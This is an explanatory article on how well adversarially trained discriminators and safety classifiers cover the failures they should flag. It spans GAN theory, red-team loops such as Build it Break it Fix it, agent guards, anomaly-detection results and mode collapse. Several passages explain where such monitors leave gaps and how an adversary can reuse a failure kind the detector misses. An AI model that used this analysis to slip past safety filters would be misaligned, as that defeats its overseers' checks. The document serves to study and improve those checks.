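# How completely adversarially trained discriminators cover the failures they are meant to detect

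## What does it mean for a detector to cover a space of failures?

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell a generator's outputs from real or acceptable ones. The generator can be a model that produces images or text, or a group of people who write bad examples on purpose. In adversarial training, the generator looks for outputs that get past the discriminator, and the discriminator then trains on them. Researchers first used this method to produce realistic images. Developers of language models now use a version of it to build filters that block harmful text or actions.

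An adversarially trained discriminator learns from the failures its generator produces. The space of possible failures is far larger, so the discriminator never trains on part of it, and the size of that part determines how far people can rely on the discriminator. "Detector" here means any classifier that flags undesired outputs, whether or not it was trained against a generator.

Most detectors give each output a score, and their operators choose a threshold above which the system blocks it. A missed failure is a bad output that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a good output that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a classifier to block story sentences in which a character gets hurt, and set the threshold at about 0.002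 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ordinary outputs, their first classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences but blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. That many false alarms was acceptable because the generator could always write another sentence and human raters liked the filtered stories about as well as the unfiltered ones, but it would not be acceptable in a customer-service system. A claim about coverage means little without a false-alarm rate, since a detector could catch every failure by blocking every output.

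### Two training loops called adversarial

The older loop is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It has two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into, say, an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Both networks train on one quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ tries to lower:

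$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In practice, training alternates between $D$ and $G$. The algorithm draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts $D$ to score the real ones higher and the generated ones lower. Then it draws fresh noise and adjusts $G$ so that $D$ scores its images higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They derive a formula for the best discriminator in an ideal case, where the generator ends up reproducing the data exactly and $D$ returns ½ for every image. People who train GANs usually want the generator and discard the discriminator.

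In the red-team loop the detector is the product. A red team is a group of people, or models, who search deliberately for inputs or outputs on which a system fails. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, described the loop in four steps:

1. Build a classifier, in their case one that flags offensive messages.
2. Ask crowdworkers to break it by writing messages that they consider offensive and that the classifier marks as safe.
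3. Fix it by training a new classifier on those messages along with the old data.
4. Repeat against the new classifier.

They also asked crowdworkers for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and compared a sample of 100 of these ordinary messages with 100 adversarial ones. Profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and in none of the adversarial ones. Negation rose from 12% to 23%, figurative language from 11% to 19%, and messages that take some knowledge of the world to understand from 8% to 14%. So the loop does produce more of some kinds of messages that ordinary data collection finds less often. Which kinds it produces depends on the current classifier's weaknesses and on what the crowdworkers think to try.

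In newer versions, models do the crowd's work. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as e-mail or a file system. In each round, they sorted the guard's errors by category and listed the categories with too few examples. Language models in specialist roles then wrote new tasks that targeted those errors and categories. Each unsafe task had a harmless twin that differed in a single detail, such as a permission or recipient, and a reviewing model checked the workflow and labels before the pair joined the training data. This search is more systematic than a crowd's, but a kind of failure outside its categories never shows up as a gap.

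The loops also differ in where the labels come from. In a GAN, an image is "fake" if the generator made it, so nobody has to judge it. In the red-team loop, someone must decide whether each example counts as a failure, which makes each round slow or dependent on another model's judgement. Ziegler and colleagues say the red-team loop should work if the attacks "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs", but whether they do depends on what "cover" means.

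### Three senses of coverage

Failures tend to come in kinds, which are groups of failing outputs that share a cause or a form, so that learning from some of them helps with the rest. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. The errors clustered around particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. For two other models, on other problems, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors.

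Some kinds of failure also occur more often than others. Hatton cites an example from ordinary software, an IBM study in which Ed Adams traced most observed failures to only about 2% of the faults, while a third of the faults caused failures so rarely that they might as well never have caused any.

When failures include a few common kinds and many rare ones, there are at least three ways to measure how much a detector catches. Let $p_i$ be the share of all failing outputs that are of kind $i$, and let $d_i$ be the fraction of that kind that the detector flags.

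- **Coverage by frequency** is the share of failing outputs that the detector flags, $\sum_i p_i d_i$.
- **Coverage by kind** is the share of kinds that it flags reliably, say with $d_i$ of at least 0.95.
- **Worst-case coverage** is the detection rate on the kind it handles worst, $\min_i d_i$.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of failure, the kind at rank $r$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/r$, and failures make up 0.1% of outputs. A detector always catches the 100 most common kinds and never catches the other 900. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 is about 5.19, and the same sum up to 1/1000 is about 7.49, so the detector flags 5.19/7.49, or 69%, of failing outputs. It covers 10% of the kinds, and its worst-case coverage is zero. The failures it misses make up about 0.031% of all outputs.

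Other detectors facing the same 1,000 kinds would score quite differently:

| What the detector catches | By frequency | By kind | Worst case | Undetected failures, share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 commonest kinds | 69% | 10% | 0% | 0.031% |
| The 473 commonest kinds | 90% | 47% | 0% | 0.010% |
| Everything except the 100 commonest | 31% | 90% | 0% | 0.069% |
| 95% of every kind | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0.005% |

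Raising frequency-weighted coverage from 69% to 90% requires a detector to catch almost five times as many kinds of failure. The rarest kind occurs about once in 7.5 million outputs, and a detector that missed only that kind would still score zero in the worst case.

The 1/rank pattern is an assumption, and a steeper or flatter one would change the numbers. People who build other kinds of detectors are familiar with the gap. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), on cameras that warn visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles, notes that people and cars make up 36.2% of the obstacles in its test images, so a model could have a strong overall detection rate "while missing every fire hydrant". To address this, it reports the rate for each class of obstacle separately.

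### Why the space is so large

A failing piece of text has a subject, a form (a poem, a piece of code, a polite question), a language and a context. Even with only fifty subjects, twenty forms, thirty languages and ten contexts, there are 300,000 combinations. Context matters because, as Dinan and colleagues found, whether a message is offensive depends critically on the conversation before it. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) write in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* that testing every combination of factors that could make a large model fail is infeasible, and that a model may fail on one case and do well on another that looks much like it. A similar problem arises in the theory of GANs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) observe in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the number of separate peaks in a distribution can grow exponentially with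 its number of dimensions, while the training sample stays far smaller.

An agent's failures also depend on which tools it uses and the order in which it acts. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) listed 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, such as e-mail or payments, which give 286,440 combinations. They sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and method, removed combinations that made no sense or repeated others, and turned 1,600 of the remaining 39,078 candidate goals into working tests. Even these lists leave out the order of events, which matters for agents. Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent that gathers personal data for an authorised report. A guard that checks one step at a time cannot distinguish this from gathering the data to send it to an outside party, which would not be allowed.

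However, there may be far fewer kinds of failure than combinations, depending partly on how well the detector generalises. If a detector that has learned to recognise a request in English also recognises it in Swahili, the two versions count as one kind rather than two, and 300,000 combinations may reduce to a few hundred kinds. A list of categories is therefore not enough to work out how many kinds there are.

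### Who draws the boundaries

In practice, people define the space of failures with a list of categories, and the lists differ. Gu and colleagues sort agent failures along four axes with 12, 10, 10 and 8 categories, which allows 9,600 combinations. *ATBench* (2026), a set of tests in the same field, uses three axes with 8, 14 and 10 categories, which allows 1,120. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards of a public standard into 7 categories, partly because some hazards had too little training data to stand alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier trained on synthetic examples, includes categories with few examples among the risks of a detailed scheme. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, reports that the field has no full consensus on how to define the categories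 and that many laboratories keep their own.

Whether a response counts as a failure can also depend on the scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) swapped the scoring methods of five sets of safety tests that all draw on the usage policies of major AI providers. One method scored 97% of the responses to a set of prompts as unsafe, while another scored about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. Categories with the same name did not reliably match across tests either. Different tests' model rankings for the same harm agreed more closely than a single test's rankings for different harms in only four of ten categories.

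In the invented example, the detector catches the 100 most common of 1,000 kinds of failure. If we group the other 900 into a single kind called "other", coverage by kind rises from 10% to 99%, because the same detector now catches 100 kinds out of 101. Grouping all 1,000 kinds into one raises worst-case coverage from zero to 69%. Of the three measures, only coverage by frequency doesn't depend on how we group failures, though it still depends on what we count as a failure.

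### Random errors and adversaries

When failures arise by accident in ordinary use, coverage by frequency is the relevant measure. In the example, a million outputs contain about 1,000 failures, and the detector misses about 307 of them. If some failures do far more damage than others, each should be weighted by its harm. The frequencies must also match those in the place where the system will run. Sagar and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that fails equally often in rain and in snow; in a tropical city, only the failures in rain matter. Scale also matters because a behaviour too rare to appear in any test can still appear once a model is widely used, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

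An adversary ignores the frequencies. Someone who finds that kind 101 gets through can use it every time, and a detector with 69% coverage by frequency does nothing to stop them, so worst-case coverage is the figure that matters. Coverage by kind also has some value, because the attacker must first find a kind the detector misses. Someone who tries the 1,000 kinds in random order gets past the example's detector on the first attempt nine times in ten. If the detector missed only 10 kinds, they would need about 90 attempts on average, and the operators may notice before then.

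The two situations call for different tests, and results from one cannot be converted into results for the other. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains, sampling from a fixed distribution of prompts keeps failures in their true proportions but finds too few of the rare ones to measure, whereas automated red teaming finds many more by shifting the distribution towards prompts that cause them. The success rate of red-team attempts therefore does not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a failure rate depends on the model, the search procedure and the scoring rule, so changing the procedure alone can change the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cautions that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks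 are low, because teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

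## What does a discriminator learn from the generator it is trained against?

An ideal discriminator's score for an output depends on how often the output occurs in the reference data and how often the generator produces it, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed when they introduced the GAN. This dependence explains why discriminators often make poor detectors, and why they can work better when the generator imitates the reference data poorly.

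### The ideal discriminator

Let $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ in the reference data and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ its probability among the generator's outputs. If we hold the generator fixed, the GAN objective becomes a sum over all possible outputs:

$$V(D) = \int \big[\, p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\,dx$$

Suppose the discriminator can set its score at each $x$ without affecting its scores anywhere else. Then we can maximise the expression in brackets separately at each point. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{real}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ and $y$ for the score. The slope of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero when $y = a/(a+b)$. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum:

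$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

If an output appears three times in a batch of real examples and once in an equally large batch of generated ones, a discriminator of unlimited size learns to score it 3/4. An actual network has limited size and cannot set every score independently, but even the unlimited discriminator misses some failures.

Suppose the reference data are almost all acceptable, but three kinds of failure each appear in 1 of every 100,000 examples. The generator produces the first kind in 5% of its outputs, the second in one output per million, and the third never. A fourth kind appears in neither the reference data nor the generator's outputs. "Equilibrium" in the last column means that the generator has learned to reproduce the reference data exactly.

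| Output | Share of reference data | Share of generator's outputs | Ideal score | Score at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 99.997% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Common failure | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Rare failure | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Failure never generated | 0.001% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure absent from both | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

A low score means "probably generated", so the discriminator easily detects the common failure. But it scores the rare failure and the one the generator never produces above acceptable outputs, because both occur more often in the reference data than in the generator's outputs and are therefore evidence that an output is real. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold high enough to block the rare failure also blocks nearly all acceptable outputs.

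Cleaning the reference data helps with the rare failure. If the failure's share of that data falls to zero, the formula gives 0 divided by one in a million, which is zero, so the discriminator catches it. But this assumes training on the whole distribution. A training run that draws a million generated outputs has a 37% chance of never drawing this failure.

If the generator never produces a failure, removing that failure from the data changes the optimal discriminator's score for it from 1 to 0/0, which is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined outside the supports of the two distributions, that is, for outputs that have zero probability under both the data and the generator. A trained network still returns a number for such an output, but the number depends on how the network extrapolates from other examples, and nothing in training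 corrects it.

Language models usually give every possible string some probability, so almost nothing lies strictly outside their support. But a failure with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will never appear in a training batch, so the discriminator learns no more about it than if its probability were zero.

The discriminator also loses its ability to detect the common failure, as the last column of the table shows. As the generator improves, it makes this failure less often, and the failure's score climbs from 0.0002 towards 0.5. At equilibrium, acceptable outputs and failures all score the same. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) states that the score is 0.5 "almost everywhere" under the data distribution, meaning everywhere except on a set of outputs whose total probability in the data is zero. Outside the data, the discriminator can take any value. Training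 to equilibrium therefore gives a good generator but a worse detector than stopping earlier would have.

### Changing the training objective

The Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, replaces the discriminator with a "critic" whose score can be any number. Training raises the critic's average score on real data and lowers it on generated data, with one restriction: the score cannot change by more than the distance between two points. Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, worked out the best critic under this restriction. For an output $x$ that the generator can produce, with training examples $x_i$, it is

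$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[\, D^*(x_i) - \lVert x - x_i\rVert \,\big]$$

So a generated output scores lower the further it lies from the training examples. This is closer to what a detector needs than a ratio of two frequencies. But they also prove that the critic's values outside the generator's support and the training examples have no effect on the objective. The restriction on slope limits those values a little, since a new failure at distance 3 from a training example can score at most 3 above or below that example's score. This limit is very loose for failures far from all the examples.

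Han and colleagues think discriminators detect anomalies in practice because generators are imperfect. A generator learning to draw clothes also draws shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, and the discriminator learns to give low scores to those and to anything similar.

### Reusing discriminators to find anomalies

For several years, researchers tried to use trained GAN discriminators as anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag whatever differs from them. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), who wanted to find faults in aircraft sensor data, objected in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what its generator produced during training. They quoted Goodfellow's warning that a discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things".

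They tested the critic as an outlier detector anyway. When the data were seven clusters of points arranged around a circle in a plane, the critic's scores looked useful for picking out points away from the clusters. Next they trained a Wasserstein GAN on handwritten digits from 1 to 9 and showed the critic zeros. Its scores for the zeros overlapped with its scores for the other digits, so it could not separate them. They suspected that the number of dimensions was the cause, since each digit image has 784 pixels and the points in the plane had two coordinates. This is plausible, because a generator's mistakes can surround seven clusters in a plane but reach only a tiny part of a 784-dimensional space.

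Most later studies report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds and all the anomalies in the test, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still always miss one kind of anomaly.

*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2018) describes how detection improves and then worsens during training. At first, the generator's outputs are nearly random, and the discriminator draws a loose boundary far from the normal data. The boundary tightens as the outputs improve. Detection worsens once the generator starts to match the normal data and the discriminator's scores drift towards ½.

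Wang and colleagues penalised the generator for giving high probability to normal data, so that it kept producing anomalies close to the normal examples. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, treating each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The average AUROC rose only from 0.647 to 0.657, and it fell for three of the ten classes. Combining the scores of several independently trained discriminators helped more, raising the average to 0.687. The combined detector was still weak, and they chose when to stop training by checking performance on a small holdout set.

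Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Old is Gold*, found that a GAN's detection performance could change sharply from one pass through the training data to the next. In their system, the generator takes an image and tries to reproduce it, and the discriminator scores the reproduction. They changed what the discriminator learned in four steps:

1. Train the GAN as usual, and save a copy of the generator after its first pass through the data, when its reproductions are still poor.
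2. Once the generator is good, freeze both copies.
3. Make "pseudo-anomalies" by averaging two of the old generator's reproductions and passing the result through the new generator.
4. Train the discriminator for another 75 steps to separate good images (real ones and the new generator's reproductions) from bad ones (the old generator's reproductions and the pseudo-anomalies).

On UCSD Ped2, a set of videos of a walkway where the anomalies include bicycles, skateboards and vehicles, the repair raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.981, and the score stayed steady over a wide range of training lengths. Skipping the pass through the new generator in step 3 lowered AUROC to 0.885, which is worse than with no repair. At test time the discriminator sees only the new generator's reproductions, so it needed examples of how that generator distorts unusual inputs.

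Another repair uses more generators. Han and colleagues trained three generators and three discriminators together, pairing them at random, so that each discriminator saw outputs from all three generators. They expected the three generators together to produce a wider range of outputs than any one alone. They also used CIFAR-10, but with one class as the anomaly and nine as normal, so their scores are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. The average AUROC rose from 0.611 to 0.685 for a system called f-AnoGAN, and from 0.731 to 0.868 for another called Skip-GANomaly.

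The ensemble improved detection of some classes and worsened it for others. With Skip-GANomaly, the score for birds rose from 0.448, which is worse than guessing, to 0.998, but the score for frogs fell from 0.931 to 0.764, and the scores for cars and planes also fell. The average still rose, and the lowest score for any class went from 0.448 to 0.691. These systems combine the discriminator's internal features with the generator's reproduction error, so the discriminator isn't responsible for all of the improvement, but Han and colleagues found that most of the ensemble's gain came through the discriminator's part of the score.

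### Why a useful discriminator needs an imperfect generator

In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) had already proved a similar result for semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their discriminator sorted examples into $K$ real classes plus one class for fakes. They proved that if the generator matches the data perfectly, the fake class adds nothing, because for every solution that fits the labelled examples alone, even a bad one, an equally good solution to the full problem makes the same choices among the real classes.

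The paper instead calls for a "complement generator", which fills the gaps between classes and stays out of the classes themselves. It proves by contradiction that such a generator helps. The discriminator turns each example into a list of features, and a class's score is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose the discriminator mistakes a cat for a dog. Then the cat has a positive dog score, and so does some labelled dog. Because the score is a weighted sum, every point on the straight line between their features also has a positive dog score. But that line crosses the gap between the classes, where the generator has placed fakes and training has pushed the dog score to zero or below. The score there cannot be both, so the discriminator cannot make this mistake.

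The proof assumes that there are gaps between the classes, that the discriminator classifies every training example correctly, and that the generator supplies unlimited fakes throughout the gaps. Dai and colleagues built such a generator for a two-dimensional toy problem by sampling evenly from a box and removing the points that lay on the data, and the resulting boundaries were almost perfect. Even sampling has far more space to cover when the data are images. If each side of the box is divided into ten, there are 100 cells to fill in two dimensions and $10^{784}$ for digit images, which have one dimension per pixel.

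Practical generators fill much less. Dai and colleagues studied an earlier method, feature matching, which trains the generator only to match the average features of the real data. In their high-dimensional experiments, the generators collapsed onto a few kinds of output, leaving some gaps empty. These gaps correspond to the 0/0 row of the table, and Dai and colleagues write that the prediction there is "under-determined" and depends entirely on how smooth the network is.

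*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) objects that requiring a complement generator is too demanding, because such a generator would have to produce every possible fake. It argues that an imperfect generator is enough if some of its fakes fall between real examples, at least one of which has a label. This is a fair correction for sorting known classes, since a few fakes in the right gap can separate cats from dogs. It is less reassuring for failure detection, because failures can lie in any direction from the acceptable outputs, including directions where there is no other known class. A failure detector therefore needs a boundary that surrounds the acceptable outputs.

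### Bringing in real failures

Researchers can improve a discriminator with outside evidence about failures, either by using real failures to choose among discriminators or by training on them.

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, took the first route. They worked on open-set recognition, which requires a classifier to detect outliers, images that belong to none of its known classes. They trained an ordinary GAN on images of the known classes and saved the discriminator at many points during training. Neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked as a detector. They then tested the saved versions on real outliers and kept the one that best separated them from images of the known classes. That version worked well, although it had not been trained on any outliers.

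They also ran the GAN on features instead of pixels, using the internal representation of a classifier that already recognised the known classes. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of the best earlier method they compared.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Discriminator on pixels | Discriminator on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.968 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
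| CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 0.809 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

The chosen discriminator beat the earlier methods on every dataset when it used features, but only on CIFAR-10 when it used pixels. Much of the result therefore comes from a good representation, and the rest from choosing which saved version of the discriminator to use. Kong and Ramanan report that this selection still worked when the outliers used for it came from a different source than those in the test. One reason may be that picking one saved version out of, say, a hundred gives little opportunity to memorise particular outliers. They contrast this with training an ordinary classifier on the outliers, which tends to overfit to the ones it has seen.

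A much larger comparison suggests that such results depend heavily on the examples used to choose a model's settings. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) trained more than a million models of many types. On CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images, where anomalies differ from normal images more in subject than in overall appearance, one type of GAN ranked first when the researchers used known anomalies to choose its settings, but last when they had only normal images to choose with. Even the best models reached only 0.72 and 0.74 on these two datasets. Škvára and colleagues suspect that with enough known anomalies, choosing settings amounts to ordinary supervised training.

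Tian, Su and Yin (2022), in *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs*, trained on the failures directly. They assumed that people had collected some anomalies, but only of a few kinds, and they gave these to the discriminator as a third set of examples with the same target score as the generator's outputs. Leaving aside an extra network in their system, the ideal discriminator becomes

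$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{collected}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

In the earlier example, the failure that was never generated scored 1. If it makes up 1% of the collected failures, its score falls to 0.001 and stays at or below that however good the generator becomes. The collected examples therefore solve both problems for the kinds of failure they include, because the generator no longer has to produce those failures and the discriminator doesn't forget them at equilibrium. The formula doesn't help the discriminator detect kinds of failure that nobody has collected.

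In practice, a discriminator may still get better at detecting failures that were absent from its training, because networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues treated one class as normal and collected anomalies from just one of the other nine, equal in number to 1% of the normal images. AUROC rose from 0.650 with no collected anomalies to 0.802. The test included all nine anomalous classes, so part of the gain could have come from the class already seen. But perfect detection of that class alone would have raised the average to only about 0.69, so most of the improvement must have come from the other eight.

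An ordinary classifier with the same collected images scored 0.556, barely better than guessing. With twenty times as many collected images, it scored 0.805, against 0.848 for the GAN, so the GAN's advantage was largest when failures were scarce. Tian and colleagues flagged anomalies mainly by how badly the generator reproduced an image. They did not use the discriminator's score, because discriminator scores generally do worse. Their discriminator improved detection indirectly, by keeping the generator away from the collected anomalies.

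### Discriminators in language-model training

These experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and mostly used small images, short videos and tables of measurements. Their scores are weak evidence of how well a current language model would recognise an unfamiliar failure, because it starts with far richer features than any of these networks had. The formula, however, applies to discriminators of any size trained with this objective.

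Developers still use GAN-type discriminators in language-model training, mostly to shape the generator. GANPO, a 2026 method for training language models on human preferences, uses discriminators to compare the internal representations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) of the model in training with those of a fixed reference model. It penalises the model in training when the two differ, which keeps it from drifting too far from the reference while it learns what people prefer. In the ideal case, GANPO succeeds and the discriminators can no longer tell the two models apart, which would make them useless for filtering bad outputs. They were also never given labels for which outputs were bad.

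Guards trained on labelled failures, such as StepSafe's, are more like Tian and colleagues' discriminator than an ordinary GAN's. Their negative examples don't disappear as a generator improves, because the developers keep them in the training data. But the developers must first find each kind of failure, or hope that the guard generalises to it from the kinds they have found.

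## Can a discriminator of limited size tell that something is missing?

The ideal discriminator, which can set its score for every output separately, would detect a generator that produced only part of what it should. If the reference data contain an endless variety of faces and the generator can produce only a thousand, each of those thousand is far more common among the generator's outputs than in the data. The ideal discriminator therefore scores each of them close to zero, in effect memorising everything the generator can produce.

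A real discriminator has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, so it can memorise only a limited amount. It also scores one output at a time, and a single well-drawn face contains no evidence that other faces are missing. Mode collapse occurs when a generator settles on a few kinds of output and stops producing the others. Arora and colleagues calculated how much variety in the output is enough to hide mode collapse from a discriminator of a given size.

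### The neural net distance

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all discriminators that a network with $p$ parameters can represent, each giving scores between 0 and 1. The neural net distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest gap in average score that any discriminator in the set achieves:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)] \,\Big|$$

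If the distance between the real and generated distributions is 0.1, no discriminator in the set that answers only "real" or "generated" can classify samples from an equal mixture of the two with more than 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator wins, to within $\varepsilon$, when the distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

The Wasserstein distance uses the same formula but allows every function within the Wasserstein critic's slope limit, however large a network it would take to compute. It equals the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so distributions with a small Wasserstein distance are alike. A small neural net distance may mean only that networks of that size can't distinguish the distributions.

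Training uses samples and never the full distributions. Arora and colleagues proved that this does little harm if the samples are large enough. With at least

$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples from each distribution, the neural net distance between the samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the distance between the full distributions, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$. Here $\Delta$ limits the size of the terms in the training objective, $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how steeply they change, and $c$ is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The proof takes four steps:

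1. Fix one discriminator. Its average score over $m$ random examples is usually close to its average over the whole distribution, and the chance of a large deviation shrinks exponentially as $\varepsilon^2 m$ grows.
2. Replace the infinite set of discriminators with a fine grid. A small change in the parameters changes the scores only slightly, so a finite number of parameter settings can represent all the others. The logarithm of that number grows roughly as $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$.
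3. Add up the chances of a large deviation over the whole grid. If $m$ is as large as the formula requires, the total is still tiny, so every discriminator on the grid has an accurate average.
4. Extend this to the discriminators between grid points, each of which scores almost exactly like its nearest neighbour on the grid.

The theorem holds because "there aren't too many distinct discriminators". This helps training, since a comparison of samples carries over to outputs that nobody has sampled. But it also means that if no discriminator in the set can distinguish a sample of $m$ examples from the full distribution, a poor generator can pass by repeating those $m$ examples. A discriminator with $p$ parameters therefore cannot tell a distribution from one with a support of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors. Collecting more reference data doesn't help, because the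 discriminator's size sets the limit.

### How much can go missing

For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million outputs. The logarithm multiplies this by about 16 if we ignore the steepness terms, and the unknown constant could make the result much larger or smaller. With a billion parameters and the same $\varepsilon$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 billion.

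These are large sets of outputs, and a random sample of 100 million leaves out only very rare things. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of failure, the rarest kind occurs about once in 7.5 million outputs, so a sample of that size would contain it about 13 times. The generator in the proof would repeat outputs, but it would still produce all 1,000 kinds.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a more serious problem for rare kinds. If a generator omits kinds that together make up a share $\delta$ of the target distribution and produces everything else in the right proportions, the gap in average score is at most $\delta$ for a discriminator of any size. In the example, the 527 rarest kinds make up 10% of all failures, so a generator that imitated the failures could omit all of these kinds and still win to within 0.1.

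This matters when developers train a generator to imitate known failures so that a detector has more examples to learn from. The generator can succeed against the discriminator while producing fewer than half the kinds of failure in the collection, which leaves the detector with no synthetic examples of the rest. The detector's coverage by frequency might fall only slightly, but its coverage by kind could be poor and its worst-case coverage could be zero.

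The limit has a different meaning for a system that trains to pass as acceptable, because its reference data are acceptable outputs and a generator that merely repeats a sample of them commits no failures. The tolerance again allows something worse, since a system that fails in 5% of its outputs and is perfect in the rest stays within 0.05 of the target. The discriminator may still recognise every one of those failures, because giving each a score of zero would produce a gap of only 0.05 in the average score. A system whose outputs are mostly or all unacceptable can pass only if the discriminator can't recognise what is wrong with them. The discriminator's limited memory isn't enough to show that this can happen, but a later result from cryptography shows that it can, under an assumption.

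### Testing for collapse with the birthday paradox

The theory shows that a collapsed generator could fool the discriminator, but not that training produces one. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested trained GANs for collapse using a method based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs, each with about a 1 in 365 chance of a match.

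Suppose a generator produces $N$ different images equally often. A sample of $s$ images contains about $s^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$, so the chance of at least one duplicate is about $1-e^{-s^2/2N}$. That chance reaches one half when $s$ is about $1.2\sqrt{N}$. So if samples of size $s$ contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator's support size $N$ is roughly $s^2$.

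Two generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and people judged whether any of these pairs were near-duplicates. The program compared faces by their pixels, but it compared CIFAR-10 images by their features in a trained classifier, because pixel distance was a poor measure of similarity for those photographs.

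| Generator | Images | Sample size with duplicates at least half the time | Implied support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | About 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, with three generators | Faces | About 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | Faces | About 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | CIFAR-10 cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | CIFAR-10 planes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The real face dataset had more than 200,000 images, so the first two generators produced less variety than the data they learned from. The same is true of the cars and frogs, since CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of each. The duplicates looked quite different from the nearest real images, so the generators had not simply memorised their training data.

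Using three generators instead of one made no clear difference to the faces. This is a reason to be cautious about the variety Han and colleagues expected from their ensemble, although they paired and trained their networks differently.

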